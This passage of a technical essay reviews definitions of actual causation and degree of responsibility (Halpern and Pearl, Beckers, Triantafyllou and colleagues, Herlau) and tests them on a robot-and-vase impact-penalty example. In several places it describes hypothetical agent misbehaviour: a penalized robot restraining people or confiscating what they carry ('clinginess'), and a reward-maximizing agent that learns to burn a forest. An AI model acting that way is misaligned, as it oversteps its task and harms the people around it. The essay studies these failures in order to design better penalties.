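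Another of Halpern's examples is closer to the situation of an agent that shares its environment with others. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause under every version of the definition. If 50 would have been enough, the 2015 definition counts the two companies together as the cause. If it took 80, only company A is a cause under that definition, because A's 100 would have killed the fish whatever B did. Under the earlier definitions, B is also a cause in this last case if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100.

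It would be strange for B's charge to depend on options that A never used. But charging B nothing also seems wrong, and Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause. He isn't sure what the right answer is. Older versions of the definition also remain in use. Chockler notes that existing work on checking hardware and software designs relies on the earlier definition, including an IBM tool that marks the causes of a failure on a timing diagram. A designer who borrows such a tool will also get the earlier definition's results in cases like this one.

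### Antidotes and bystanders

Two kinds of case are harder for the whole approach. The first is called bogus prevention. An assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind and doesn't put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. Most people would say that the antidote didn't cause the survival, since there was no poison to neutralize. The 2001 and 2005 definitions count it as a cause, because they let the modeller suppose that the assassin had used the poison. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. Halpern doesn't find this so unreasonable, though he accepts that intuitions may differ.

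A similar case can arise with a penalty. Suppose the robot locks the storeroom for an hour, and the designer counts keeping people out as a side effect. Nobody gets in, but nobody tries the door either. If the penalty covers parts of causes, the robot is still penalized for keeping people out.

Changing how the definition treats contingencies can't fully solve this. Let $A = 1$ if the assassin leaves the coffee alone, $G = 1$ if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and $V = 1$ if the victim survives. Then $V = \max(A, G)$, which is also the equation for the overdetermined vase. Any definition that uses only the equations and the values must therefore treat the bodyguard and the careless robot alike. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) calls this the problem of isomorphism. A designer who charges for parts to catch the careless robot will also charge for the locked door.

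Omissions are the other hard case. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. The neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. They would have lived if the weather had been cooler or if the neighbour had watered them, so the hot weather and the neighbour's omission are both but-for causes, and therefore actual causes under every version of the definition. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are causes. Beebee and Moore deny it, Lewis and Schaffer count them as genuine causes, and Dowe and Hall give them a secondary status. McGrath thinks it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers.

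The number of causes also grows quickly. In one of Halpern's examples, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a sick boy, Billy, forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him too. If the model has a variable for each doctor, each doctor's failure to treat Billy is a cause of his still being sick.

This is a serious problem for an impact penalty. Suppose the person knocks the vase and the robot could catch it. Let $C = 1$ if it does, so that $B = \min(P, 1 - C)$. With $P = 1$ and $C = 0$ the vase breaks, and setting $C$ to 1 would have saved it, so the robot's failure to catch the vase is a but-for cause of the breakage. A penalty measured against an inaction baseline never penalizes the robot for doing nothing, because the outcome is then the same as the baseline. A penalty based on actual causes can, which would give the robot a reason to follow people around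 and catch or confiscate whatever they might drop, a form of clinginess.

### What counts as normal

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations leave out normality, which also affects what people judge to be a cause. "Normal" can mean what usually happens, what morality or the rules require, or how something should work. They therefore add an ordering of worlds by normality to the model, where a world gives a value to every variable. They write $s \succeq s'$ if world $s$ is at least as normal as world $s'$. Some pairs of worlds may be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as normal as the other.

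The ordering changes AC2. The world that shows the dependence, called the witness, must now be at least as normal as the actual world:

$$s_{\vec{X} = \vec{x}',\, \vec{W} = \vec{w},\, \vec{u}} \;\succeq\; s_{\vec{u}}.$$

As a rough guideline, Halpern and Hitchcock rank one world as more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none have less typical ones. If some values are more typical and others less, the two worlds are usually incomparable.

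This separates the bodyguard from the careless robot. The witness for the antidote is a world in which the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard adds nothing. The poisoning makes that world less typical than the actual one, but the missing antidote makes it more typical, so the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote isn't a cause or even part of one. The witness for the overdetermined breaking of the vase is a world in which both parties are careful. If care is typical in the storeroom, this world is more normal than the actual one, and the two parties' carelessness together remains a cause.

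The same method works for the 100 doctors. Halpern ranks the possible worlds from most to least normal: no doctor is assigned to Billy and nobody treats him; one doctor is assigned and treats him; one is assigned and nobody treats him; one is assigned and another treats him. When the assigned doctor forgets, that omission is a cause because the world in which that doctor treats Billy is more normal than the actual one. The other 99 doctors' omissions aren't causes because a world in which one of them treats him is less normal than the actual one. Halpern and Hitchcock say that suitable orderings can reproduce all four philosophical positions on the neighbour and the flowers.

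A designer can use this to avoid charging a robot for standing still. If robots don't normally catch things that people drop, the world in which the robot makes the catch is less normal than the actual one, and the robot isn't charged for the breakage. But a designer who adopted actual causation to avoid choosing a baseline would have to make much the same choice when ranking worlds. Halpern and Hitchcock mention that a modeller could treat as the default either a system's starting state or what the system does when nothing disturbs it. These correspond closely to the starting-state and inaction baselines.

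Someone has to supply the ordering, and Halpern admits that this may give the modeller too much flexibility. A modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world above every possible witness. He replies that there are recognised sources of norms. A seat belt that breaks in a crash may count as a cause of a death if it fell below the legal standard, but if it met the standard, the blame goes to the circumstances of the accident. Contracts set norms for the parties who sign them, and courts compare people's conduct with that of a reasonable person. Halpern and Hitchcock also accept that norms can be subjective, though a lawyer who relies on one has to defend it. They argue that the equations are the objective part, and that judgments of actual cause serve to assign responsibility afterwards.

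That seems a good answer for a court, which judges one case at a time, after the event, but a designer must supply the norms in advance, for situations that may be hard to foresee. A list of what is normal may be just as hard to write as the list of things to leave alone that impact penalties were meant to replace. If the ordering depends on moral norms, mistakes about human values will also affect the penalty, which Turner wanted as a safeguard against such mistakes.

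The number of worlds is another problem. Three variables with two values each give only eight worlds, but the hospital model has at least 200 such variables, which give at least $2^{200}$ worlds. Halpern can ignore most of them because he wants an answer to one question. His earlier paper *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) acknowledges that a complete ranking may be infeasible when there are many variables. General rules about typical values would help, but they leave pairs of worlds incomparable whenever the rules conflict.

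The ordering can also reverse the verdict that made the 2015 definition attractive. In a staged poisoning, the bodyguard adds an antidote, and the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The antidote is a cause of the victim's survival under every version of the definition, because the victim dies if the modeller holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote. Halpern rejects this verdict on grounds of normality, because the witness is a world in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote, which contradicts the story.

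But Halpern and Hitchcock note that this case has the same structure as preemption. The witness for the preempted vase is a world in which the robot is careful and the person swings at a vase that is still standing, but the elbow misses. The robot's behaviour is more typical in this world, but the miss also contradicts the story, because $PH$ violates its equation. Under the rough guideline, this world and the actual one are incomparable, so the robot is no longer a cause. The 2005 definition allowed another witness, in which both parties are careful, but the 2015 definition rules it out because the person wasn't careful on the day. To keep charging the robot, the designer has to decide that an unexplained miss is normal enough, while an unexplained poisoning is not. That may well be reasonable, since elbows often miss, but the verdict on the preempted vase then depends on that norm as well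 as on the record of who hit what.

Other definitions share this difficulty with Halpern's. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) examines seven definitions by Andreas and Günther. One of their test cases is a railway switch that sends a train down a different track to the same destination. Beckers argues that their later definitions rely on norms to distinguish the switch from preemption, and therefore give the wrong answer for some cases of preemption in which the backup isn't unusual. A storeroom with a habitually careless person could be such a case.

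### A rival definition

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for Halpern and Pearl's approach. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls it the most influential account of actual causation, but notes that a universal definition has been hard to find and that some authors argue for using several. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) tries to avoid the usual disputes over examples by starting from the purpose of causal claims, which Beckers takes to be communicating and learning a causal model.

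Some rival definitions give more weight to how the outcome came about. In *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*, Beckers and Vennekens (2014) describe one of their own, under which anything that happens after the outcome is irrelevant to its causes. The person's elbow arrives after the vase has broken, so this definition rules it out as a cause without considering any contingency.

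Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, recommends a different definition of causation for judging what an AI system is responsible for. The definition develops an idea from legal theory, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). A set of actual events is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. An event is a direct cause if it belongs to a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient without it. Direct causes can form a chain, as when the robot's carelessness causes its push to land, which causes the vase to break. Beckers adds a counterfactual condition, that some alternative to the event would not have caused the same outcome along the same chain or any part of it.

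In the storeroom, this definition makes each careless party a cause of the joint breakage and only the robot a cause of the preempted one. It differs on the overdetermined vase, where the robot's carelessness guarantees the breakage by itself and so is a cause, not just part of one. The designer can therefore penalize the robot for it without deciding how to treat parts of causes.

The definitions also give different results for a variant of the loaded gun in which C shoots only if B does not. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, so C shoots and kills the prisoner. Under the 2015 definition, A's loading is now part of a cause. If A hadn't loaded the gun and B had tried to shoot, C would have held fire and the prisoner would have lived. Changing only one of these doesn't save the prisoner. Under Beckers's definition, A's loading isn't a cause, because it could only matter in a sufficient set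 that included B's shot, and B never fired. Beckers thinks the change to C's behaviour shouldn't affect the verdict on A, since in both versions B doesn't fire the gun that A loaded.

The equivalent in the storeroom is a trolley that the robot leaves beside the shelf. The trolley would hit the vase if the person used it, but the person carries the boxes by hand and drops one on the vase. If the robot had left no trolley and the person had tried to use one, the vase would have survived, so under the 2015 definition leaving the trolley is part of a cause. A robot penalized for parts of causes would therefore be penalized for a trolley that nobody touched. Beckers's definition avoids this penalty and still penalizes the robot in the overdetermined case, which is an advantage for a designer. It doesn't help with the locked door, though. Locking the door guarantees that nobody gets in, so under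 Beckers's definition it is a full cause, even if nobody tried the handle.

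## Actual causation for agents that act over many steps

The storeroom models so far describe a single moment, when the robot and the person are each careless or careful. But a robot takes many actions, and each one can change what it and everyone else do next. If the robot hadn't knocked the vase over in the morning, it might have done so in the afternoon, or the person might have. To say which action caused a breakage, a designer needs equations for how each agent decides what to do and for what happens to the vase.

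Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) supply such equations in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. The process in the title is a standard model of several agents that share an environment and each see only part of it. At each time step, every agent picks an action, and the environment's next state depends on its current state, the actions and chance. Each agent's information state contains whatever the agent bases its decisions on, such as what it has seen so far. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each information state.

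### Turning a decision process into a causal model

These probabilities don't settle what would have happened on a particular occasion. Suppose a hard push breaks the vase half the time and a gentle push breaks it one time in five. If a hard push has just broken the vase, the two numbers alone don't tell the designer whether a gentle push would have broken it too. Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this as Halpern does, by moving all the chance into outside factors. For agent $i$ at time $t$, the equations are

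$$S_t = f(S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, U^{S}_t), \qquad O_t = h(S_t, U^{O}_t),$$

$$I_{i,t} = m_i(O_{i,t}, I_{i,t-1}, A_{i,t-1}, U^{I}_{i,t}), \qquad A_{i,t} = p_i(I_{i,t}, U^{A}_{i,t}).$$

Here $S$ is the state of the environment, $O$ is what the agents observe, $I_i$ is agent $i$'s information state and $A_i$ is its action. The symbol $A_{t-1}$, which has no agent index, stands for all the agents' actions at the previous step. The functions $f$, $h$, $m_i$ and $p_i$ are deterministic, and the $U$s are the outside factors that make up the context.

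To find out what would have happened if agent $i$ had acted differently at time $t$, the modeller intervenes on $A_{i,t}$ and recalculates what follows, including later decisions, which may change too. Causal models that fit the same probabilities can give different answers to this question, so the modeller also has to choose among them.

### The assassin and the bodyguard

Triantafyllou and colleagues use two stories to show what goes wrong when existing definitions are applied to agents who react. In the first, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it already contains poison. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

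Let $A_1 = 1$ if the assassin uses the first chance, $A_2 = 1$ if the assassin uses the second, and $D = 1$ if the victim dies. Then

$$A_2 = 1 - A_1, \qquad D = \max(A_1, A_2).$$

Setting $A_1$ to 0 makes $A_2 = 1$ and the victim still dies, so the first poisoning fails the but-for test on its own. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a version of the test that also accepts sets of actions, as long as no smaller set passes. The smallest set that passes here is the first poisoning together with the later decision to leave the water alone, but it is strange to count leaving the water alone as part of what killed the victim. Halpern's 2015 definition gives a better answer because it allows the modeller to hold $A_2$ at its actual value of 0 while setting $A_1$ to 0. The victim then survives, so the first poisoning is a cause by itself.

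A penalty that compares what happened with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start also handles this case correctly. If a robot breaks the vase today and would otherwise have broken it tomorrow, the inaction run includes neither action, so the designer penalizes the robot for breaking the vase.

The second story is harder for Halpern's definition. A bodyguard can put an antidote into the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and then puts poison into the other glass. The antidote works only if it is in the same glass as the poison. On the day, the bodyguard picks the water, the assassin picks the wine, and the victim dies. Write $G$ for the bodyguard's glass and $A$ for the assassin's, with 0 for water and 1 for wine:

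$$A = 1 - G, \qquad D = |A - G|.$$

Setting $A$ to 0 puts both substances in the water and the victim lives, so the assassin's choice is a but-for cause. Setting $G$ to 1 instead makes the assassin switch to the water, and the victim still dies. But the 2015 definition allows the modeller to hold the assassin's choice at wine while moving the antidote to the wine. The victim then lives, so the bodyguard's choice is also a cause of the death. The two earlier versions of the definition give the same result.

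That seems wrong, since nothing the bodyguard could do would have saved the victim. The same problem arises in the storeroom if the robot can put the vase on the left or the right shelf, and a person who wants to smash it watches and goes to whichever shelf the robot picks. Under the 2015 definition, putting the vase on the left shelf is a cause of the breakage. A robot that is penalized for this breakage has a reason to restrain the person, which is the clinginess problem again.

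Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that considering normality doesn't fix the definition here. Given what the assassin wants, a world with the poison and the antidote in the same glass is less normal than the actual one. The victim survives only in such worlds, so ruling them out leaves the death without a cause. But this result seems to depend on the story leaving out the option of poisoning neither glass. If the modeller adds that option and ranks not poisoning people as more normal, the assassin's action becomes a cause again, while the bodyguard's can still be excluded.

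### A definition that includes the agents' information

Triantafyllou and colleagues draw a requirement from each story. The first, counterfactual eligibility, is that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the witness world when it took that action. At the second chance, the assassin knew the water was already poisoned. In the witness world it wasn't, so leaving the water alone can't be part of the cause.

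The second requirement is actual cause-witness minimality. Halpern's definition rules out causes with unnecessary parts, but not contingencies with unnecessary parts. In the bodyguard's case, the cause and its contingency together consist of both men's choices, although the assassin's choice is enough on its own. This requirement excludes any combination of cause and contingency that contains a smaller one that also works.

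Their own definition starts from a but-for cause, meaning a smallest set of actions that would have prevented the outcome if the agents had acted differently. It then divides this set in two. Write $\vec{A} = \vec{a}$ for the part that becomes the cause and $\vec{W}$ for the part that becomes the contingency, with $\vec{a}'$ and $\vec{w}'$ as the alternative values. Let $J_{i,t}$ be the information state that agent $i$ would be in at time $t$ once the modeller has made all these changes. If agent $i$'s action at time $t$ is in $\vec{A}$, then

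$$J_{i,t} = I_{i,t},$$

where $I_{i,t}$ is the agent's information state on the actual day. If the action is in $\vec{W}$, the two must differ. So actions that agents took on unchanged information belong to the cause, and actions for which the information would have been different belong to the contingency.

Under this definition, the cause in the example of the assassin with two chances is the first poisoning, and the contingency is that there is no poisoning at the second chance. In the bodyguard example, the only cause is the assassin's choice. The definition also restores some of the freedom that Halpern removed in 2015, because the contingency may give actions values that they never had, but only if an agent would have taken those actions on different information.

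Triantafyllou and colleagues allow only actions as causes and contingencies. This is a drawback in the case of the preempted vase, because the modeller can't hold fixed the fact that the person's elbow hit nothing. The smallest set of actions that must change to save the vase contains both the robot's push and the person's swing. If the person swings without looking, both parties have the same information in the witness world as in the actual one, so the two actions together are the cause. The person then counts as part of the cause even though their elbow never touched the vase. If the person sees the vase on the floor before swinging, their information differs between the two worlds, and the robot's push is the only cause. A designer who wants to hold only the party that hit the vase responsible would still need variables for who hit what.

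### Testing the definitions in a card game

Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to see how often these problems arise. Two teams of two players each hold cards numbered from 1 to $N$. In each round, the players see a prize card and each play one card. The team with the higher total wins points equal to the number on the prize card, and the team with more points at the end wins the game. The two agents under study followed fixed rules, such as playing the card that matches the prize, while their opponents chose partly at random. For each $N$ from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents had failed to win and looked for the plays that caused each failure.

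Even in a simple game, an outcome can have many causes. In one five-card game, every player always matched the prize and the score ended 0–0. Under the new definition, that draw has 19 combinations of cause, alternative play and contingency.

With six cards, the two agents make 12 plays between them. In at least half of these games, Halpern's 2015 definition included two or more plays in causes when the new requirement on information would have put those plays in the contingency. For the but-for test, the number was three or more. Most of these games had at least 13 causes under Halpern's definition, and most had at least four causes that broke the minimality requirement. The but-for test always meets that requirement because it has no contingencies.

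The researchers then corrected the causes and recalculated each agent's degree of responsibility using five different formulas. The largest shift in any game, summed over both agents, ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the formula. A typical shift would be smaller. Chockler and Halpern's formula was the most sensitive to the correction for information, but when the researchers removed the non-minimal causes instead, its results changed in only one game out of 250.

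These results show that the definitions often disagree in ordinary play, and that the disagreement can affect each agent's degree of responsibility. They can't show that the new definition is right, because the researchers count errors against requirements they wrote themselves, which their definition meets by design. Someone who thinks the bodyguard did contribute to the death would count errors in the same games differently.

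The researchers also knew every player's policy and every chance factor. A designer may know these in a simulator, where each random draw is easy to record. This is much harder when people are involved, because nobody has a written policy for what a person would have done. Triantafyllou and colleagues say that lifting these two assumptions is critical to making the work more applicable in practice. Halpern's 2015 definition is still used for cases with several agents. For example, *AUDITA* (2026) applies it to incidents in autonomous multi-agent systems.

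### What an agent could have prevented

The bodyguard's case raises the question of what an agent could have achieved, given how others would respond. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) address this by turning a causal model into a game. Each agent's variable becomes a move, and agents whose variables depend on those of other agents move later. In their example, a car has a distracted human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. An obstacle appears, the detector signals, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision. Turning off either device would have led to a collision, so each device's action is a but-for cause of the safe outcome.

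Their general result is that a group's choice is a Halpern–Pearl cause exactly when the group had a strategy that would avoid the outcome if the other agents acted as the causal model prescribes. For a cause that needs a contingency, some of those other agents presumably have to repeat what they actually did. Otherwise the bodyguard would have no such strategy, since the assassin always picks the other glass. Whether the other agents are allowed to respond therefore matters a great deal to a designer who thinks an agent is responsible only for what it could have prevented.

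*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In the joint version of the storeroom, the robot can guarantee that the vase survives by being careful, so a careless robot is responsible if the vase breaks. In the overdetermined version, the robot can't guarantee this, because the person might still bump the shelf. The robot therefore isn't responsible even if the person is careful and it breaks the vase alone, although the but-for test would hold it responsible. The stricter test would be a weak basis for a penalty in any room where somebody else could have done the same damage.

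### Agents that learn from actual causes

A few researchers have used these ideas to train agents. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) starts with a story about camping in a dry forest. The agent earns 10 for camping at a safe spot and 20 for camping at an unsafe one, which is easier to reach but where camping sets the forest on fire. If the forest burns, the agent loses 100. A pyromaniac will eventually burn the forest down even if the agent doesn't, so safe camping earns −90 in total and unsafe camping earns −80, and an agent that maximizes reward learns to burn the forest down.

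Herlau's method charges the agent for the fire only to the extent that it is to blame for one of the fire's actual causes. He supplies the causal model by hand and uses an earlier version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, under which unsafe camping is a cause of the fire even if the pyromaniac lights one as well. Blame for an event $X = x$ depends on how much sooner the agent makes it happen:

$$B_{X=x}(s_t, a_t) = 1 - \frac{T_{X=x}(s_t, a_t)}{T^{+}_{X=x}(s_t)}.$$

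$T$ is the expected number of steps until the event if the agent takes action $a_t$, and $T^{+}$ is the longest wait the agent could have secured, now or earlier. If the agent could have delayed a fire for 20 steps but acts so that it starts in one, its blame is $1 - 1/20 = 0.95$. Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame differently, by averaging over the situations the agent considers possible. Herlau measures time because probabilities can mislead. When the agent burns the forest first, the pyromaniac never gets to act, so the probabilities can make it look as if the agent controls whether the pyromaniac lights a fire.

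The method worked on this task. Herlau's agent camped safely and received a reward of about −90, while an agent trained with ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error, camped unsafely and received −80. Herlau's agent assigned itself a blame of 0.99 for an unsafe campfire and almost none for the pyromaniac's fire. When its actions had less reliable effects, its blame for an unsafe campfire fell to 0.74, but its reward was still close to −90.

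The forest burns down either way, so the agent gives up 10 units of reward without saving the forest. Whether that is a success depends on whether an agent should be penalized for a loss that would have happened anyway, which is disputed in earlier sections. We also seem to learn less about overdetermination from the experiment than from the story. An unsafe campfire ends the episode before the pyromaniac acts, so the variable for the pyromaniac's fire keeps its default value of 0. The campfire is then an ordinary but-for cause in the causal model. The agent is penalized for a harm it causes, but Herlau named that one harm in advance, and the penalty doesn't cover side effects in general.

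A method for finding all the changes an agent makes would help more with that. In *Did I Do That?*, Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021) trained a neural network, the Controlled Effect Network, to pick out the changes in an image that an agent controls. They considered asking whether some other action would have led to a different result, but rejected this test because it implies that an agent standing next to a box controls the box even when neither moves, since the agent could have pushed it. They also rejected comparing the agent's action with doing nothing, because an agent standing beside a bomb gets hurt by doing nothing, just as the driver crashes by letting go of the wheel.

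Instead they compare the effect of an action with what is normal, borrowing the idea from Halpern and Hitchcock. They define the normal effect as the average over all the actions the agent could have taken:

$$e^{a}_{c} = e^{a}_{p} - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{a},\, o'}\big[e^{\tilde{a}}_{p}\big].$$

Here $e^{a}_{p}$ is the change the agent sees after action $a$, the expectation is the average change over possible actions $\tilde{a}$ and next observations $o'$, and $e^{a}_{c}$ is the part the agent controls.

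The network did well in tests on small games and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In one game, the agent pressed buttons that turned on distant lights. Classifiers that saw only the changes marked by the network could tell what had happened to the lights with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. An older method, which predicts the agent's action, reached 0.41. In another game, classifiers given the network's markings tracked the agent perfectly but did poorly on a randomly moving spider, which is the correct result because the agent doesn't control the spider.

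Averaging over actions can make a penalty too small when most of the available actions cause harm. In the bomb example, the agent loses health if it moves left or stays, and loses none if it moves right. Corcoll and colleagues say that the normal outcome here is no change in health. But if the three actions count equally, the formula treats two thirds of the loss as normal, so an agent that stays is penalized for only the remaining third. Similarly, if a robot has ten ways to break a vase and one way to leave it alone, breaking it counts as mostly normal. Corcoll and colleagues describe their measure of normality as far from ideal and think it should be learned from context. They also used the network to give their agent extra reward for discovering new effects it could control, which is nearly the opposite of an impact penalty. This reward helped the agent learn to move boxes to the right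 places.

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness of the standard definitions, which is that they find too many causes. Suppose a robot pushes a block across a table while an obstacle stands far behind the block. If the obstacle had been in front of the block, the block wouldn't have moved. Under these definitions, the obstacle's position is therefore a cause of the successful push, and so is the position of every other object in the room. This resembles the hundred doctors example, but nobody can write out an ordering of all possible worlds for a room of moving objects.

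Their solution is to divide the possible states into regions, each with a list of the variables that matter there. When the obstacle is far away, moving it around within the region makes no difference, so it isn't a cause. When it is close enough to block the push, it belongs on the list. To prevent the lists from including everything, the definition requires the division that minimizes

$$\sum_{k} |\mathcal{I}_k|\,|\mathbf{b}_k|,$$

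where $|\mathcal{I}_k|$ is the number of states in region $k$ and $|\mathbf{b}_k|$ is the number of variables on its list. A variable that matters only rarely then appears as a cause only in the rare states where it matters.

The researchers trained two networks together to approximate this from recorded data. One selects which variables to keep in each state, and the other predicts the outcome from those variables alone. In a simulated task with a block and obstacles, the method misidentified causes 13% of the time, compared with 22% for the best of three earlier methods. In a small version of the game Breakout, the error rate was 3.6%, compared with 10%. Without careful tuning, the method can label nothing or everything as a cause.

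The correct answers in both tasks came from the simulator's record of which objects interacted. A penalty on actual causes would need a similar record of who hit what, and the method learns it without a hand-written causal model or a list of norms. The researchers tested only whether the method finds the right causes and didn't attach a penalty to them. The method also defines normality purely statistically, so it can't express the rule that people shouldn't bump shelves.

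More recent work makes responsibility a factor in the agent's choices, but often defines it more simply. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh expected reward against the responsibility they may incur, such as a shorter journey against a penalty for a collision. *CARGO* (2026) uses responsibility to guide how cooperating driving agents update their policies. An agent is responsible for the extra risk its action creates, for itself or others, compared with a safer action rather than with inaction. This measure covers the risk of accidents, not side effects in general.

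### Causing a change and doing harm

A designer may also want to penalize the agent only for changes that leave someone worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. An average over many cases can hide such harm. Suppose 20 vases out of 100 would break without the robot. The robot could tidy in a way that saves ten of these and breaks no others, or in a way that saves all 20 but breaks ten that would have survived. Ten vases break either way, so the average effect is the same, but the second way harms the owners of ten vases. Richens and colleagues found a similar problem when choosing drug doses with a model learned from randomized trials. Choosing by average treatment effects gave needlessly harmful doses, while their method found significantly less harmful doses that worked just as well.

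The same kind of comparison can limit the harm from software that helps people decide. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers a system that gives an expert a set of possible answers. The system does harm if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. A user sets an upper limit on the average harm, and the method looks for settings of the system that stay below it. Nobody can observe the same expert on the same case both with and without help, but under certain assumptions ordinary data are enough to estimate, or at least bound, the average harm.

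Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead define harm using actual causation. Their definition depends on whether an event caused one outcome rather than another, and on how good the actual outcome was compared with a default level. In the preempted vase example, the robot does the owner no harm under a but-for comparison, because the person's elbow would have broken the vase a moment later. Under the actual causation definition, with an intact vase as the default, the robot does harm the owner, because its push caused the vase to be broken rather than intact.

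Richens and colleagues reply that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient, so the robot can break the vase without harming an owner who was about to lose it anyway. This seems reasonable if the aim is to compensate the owner, but less convincing if it is to prevent two careless robots from each being excused because of the other.

Either definition needs some measure of how good an outcome is for the person affected. With this measure, the robot would not be penalized for a change that nobody minds, such as moving a box to an equally good place. But the penalty would then depend on knowing some human values, which Turner wanted to avoid.

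## Charging by degree of responsibility

Suppose a robot and nine other careless parties bump a shelf at the same moment and a vase breaks, though any one bump would have been enough. If the designer penalizes the robot whenever its action is part of a cause, it receives the full penalty, just as it would for breaking the vase alone. It receives no penalty if the designer counts only the difference its action made. Many people would want something in between, and a degree of responsibility provides it.

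Halpern cites experiments suggesting that people assign responsibility by something like the procedure he and Chockler proposed. Later experiments suggest that people also consider the number of ways to reach a situation in which the event matters.

### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the 2001 definition of an actual cause. An event that isn't a cause of the outcome has degree of responsibility 0. A cause has degree

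$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of variables that the modeller must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the event. The contingency may also hold variables at their actual values, but these don't count towards $k$. A but-for cause needs no changes, so its degree is 1.

Suppose all 11 voters in a two-candidate election choose the winner. Five of them would have to switch, making the count 6–5, before any remaining vote for the winner was decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the winner's six supporters is already decisive and has degree 1, while the five who voted for the loser have degree 0. In a 1,001–0 victory, each voter's degree is 1/501.

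The formula counts how many variables change but ignores how much each one changes. In Halpern's example, one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, and both support the winner. If they may split their votes, the voter with eight has degree 1. The voter with three has degree 1/2, because one change, such as splitting the eight votes 4–4, makes the three votes decisive. A voter with one vote would still have degree 1/2 if the other voter controlled 1,000. If neither voter may split their votes, the voter with three can never be decisive and has degree 0.

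Halpern calls the definition naive and suggests some alternatives. The degree could fall exponentially, as $1/2^k$. The modeller could give each variable a weight and add up the weights of the variables that change, but someone then has to choose the weights. The degree could also depend on the share of possible changes that make the event decisive. The larger voter, who casts all eight votes the same way, could cast them in eight other ways. Three of these (splits of 3–5, 4–4 and 5–3) make the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 3/8. Halpern hasn't explored the consequences of this last version.

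In the storeroom example, the original formula gives sensible results for the two simplest cases. In the joint version, each party's carelessness is a but-for cause and has degree 1. In the overdetermined version, one other party would have to be careful for the breakage to depend on the robot, so each party's carelessness has degree 1/2. With ten careless parties, the degree is 1/10 each.

### When one push arrives first

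The 2015 definition needs a different formula, because its contingencies never change anything. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a version that adds the size of the cause to the size of the contingency. For a single event that is part of a cause $\vec{X}$ with contingency $\vec{W}$, the degree is the largest value of

$$\frac{1}{|\vec{X}| + |\vec{W}|}.$$

This agrees with the original formula on the simple cases. A but-for cause has one part and an empty contingency, so its degree is 1. In the overdetermined vase case, the cause has two parts, so each has degree 1/2. In the 11–0 election, any six votes together form a smallest cause, so each vote has degree 1/6.

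The two formulas give different results for preemption. To make the breakage depend on the robot in the preempted version of the storeroom, the modeller holds $PH$ at 0, meaning the person's push still hits nothing. $PH$ was 0 on the actual day, so the original formula counts no changes and the robot's degree is 1. The newer formula counts one event in the cause and one variable in the contingency, so the robot's degree is 1/2. The person's degree is 0 under both formulas.

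Chockler and Halpern give both degrees, 1 and 1/2, in their example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first. In the more detailed model, her degree is 1 if the modeller may suppose that Billy throws and misses. If the modeller rules this out because Billy's throw is accurate, Suzy is decisive only if Billy doesn't throw. That is one change, so her degree falls to 1/2. Whether the backup should reduce the charge therefore depends on whether an unexplained miss is acceptable. The same difficulty arose with normality and preemption.

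A designer who wants the robot to receive the full penalty for a vase it broke should prefer the original formula here. But that formula does worse in the case of the bodyguard. His choice of glass for the antidote made no difference, because the assassin would always poison the other one. The original formula lets the modeller hold the assassin's choice at its actual value without lowering the degree, so the bodyguard has degree 1 for the death. The newer formula gives him 1/2, which still seems too high but is closer to zero. The formulas also give different results for the two blocks of votes when the voters may split them. Under the 2015 definition, the voter with the larger block is a but-for cause and the other voter isn't part of any cause, so the other voter's degree is 0 rather than 1/2.

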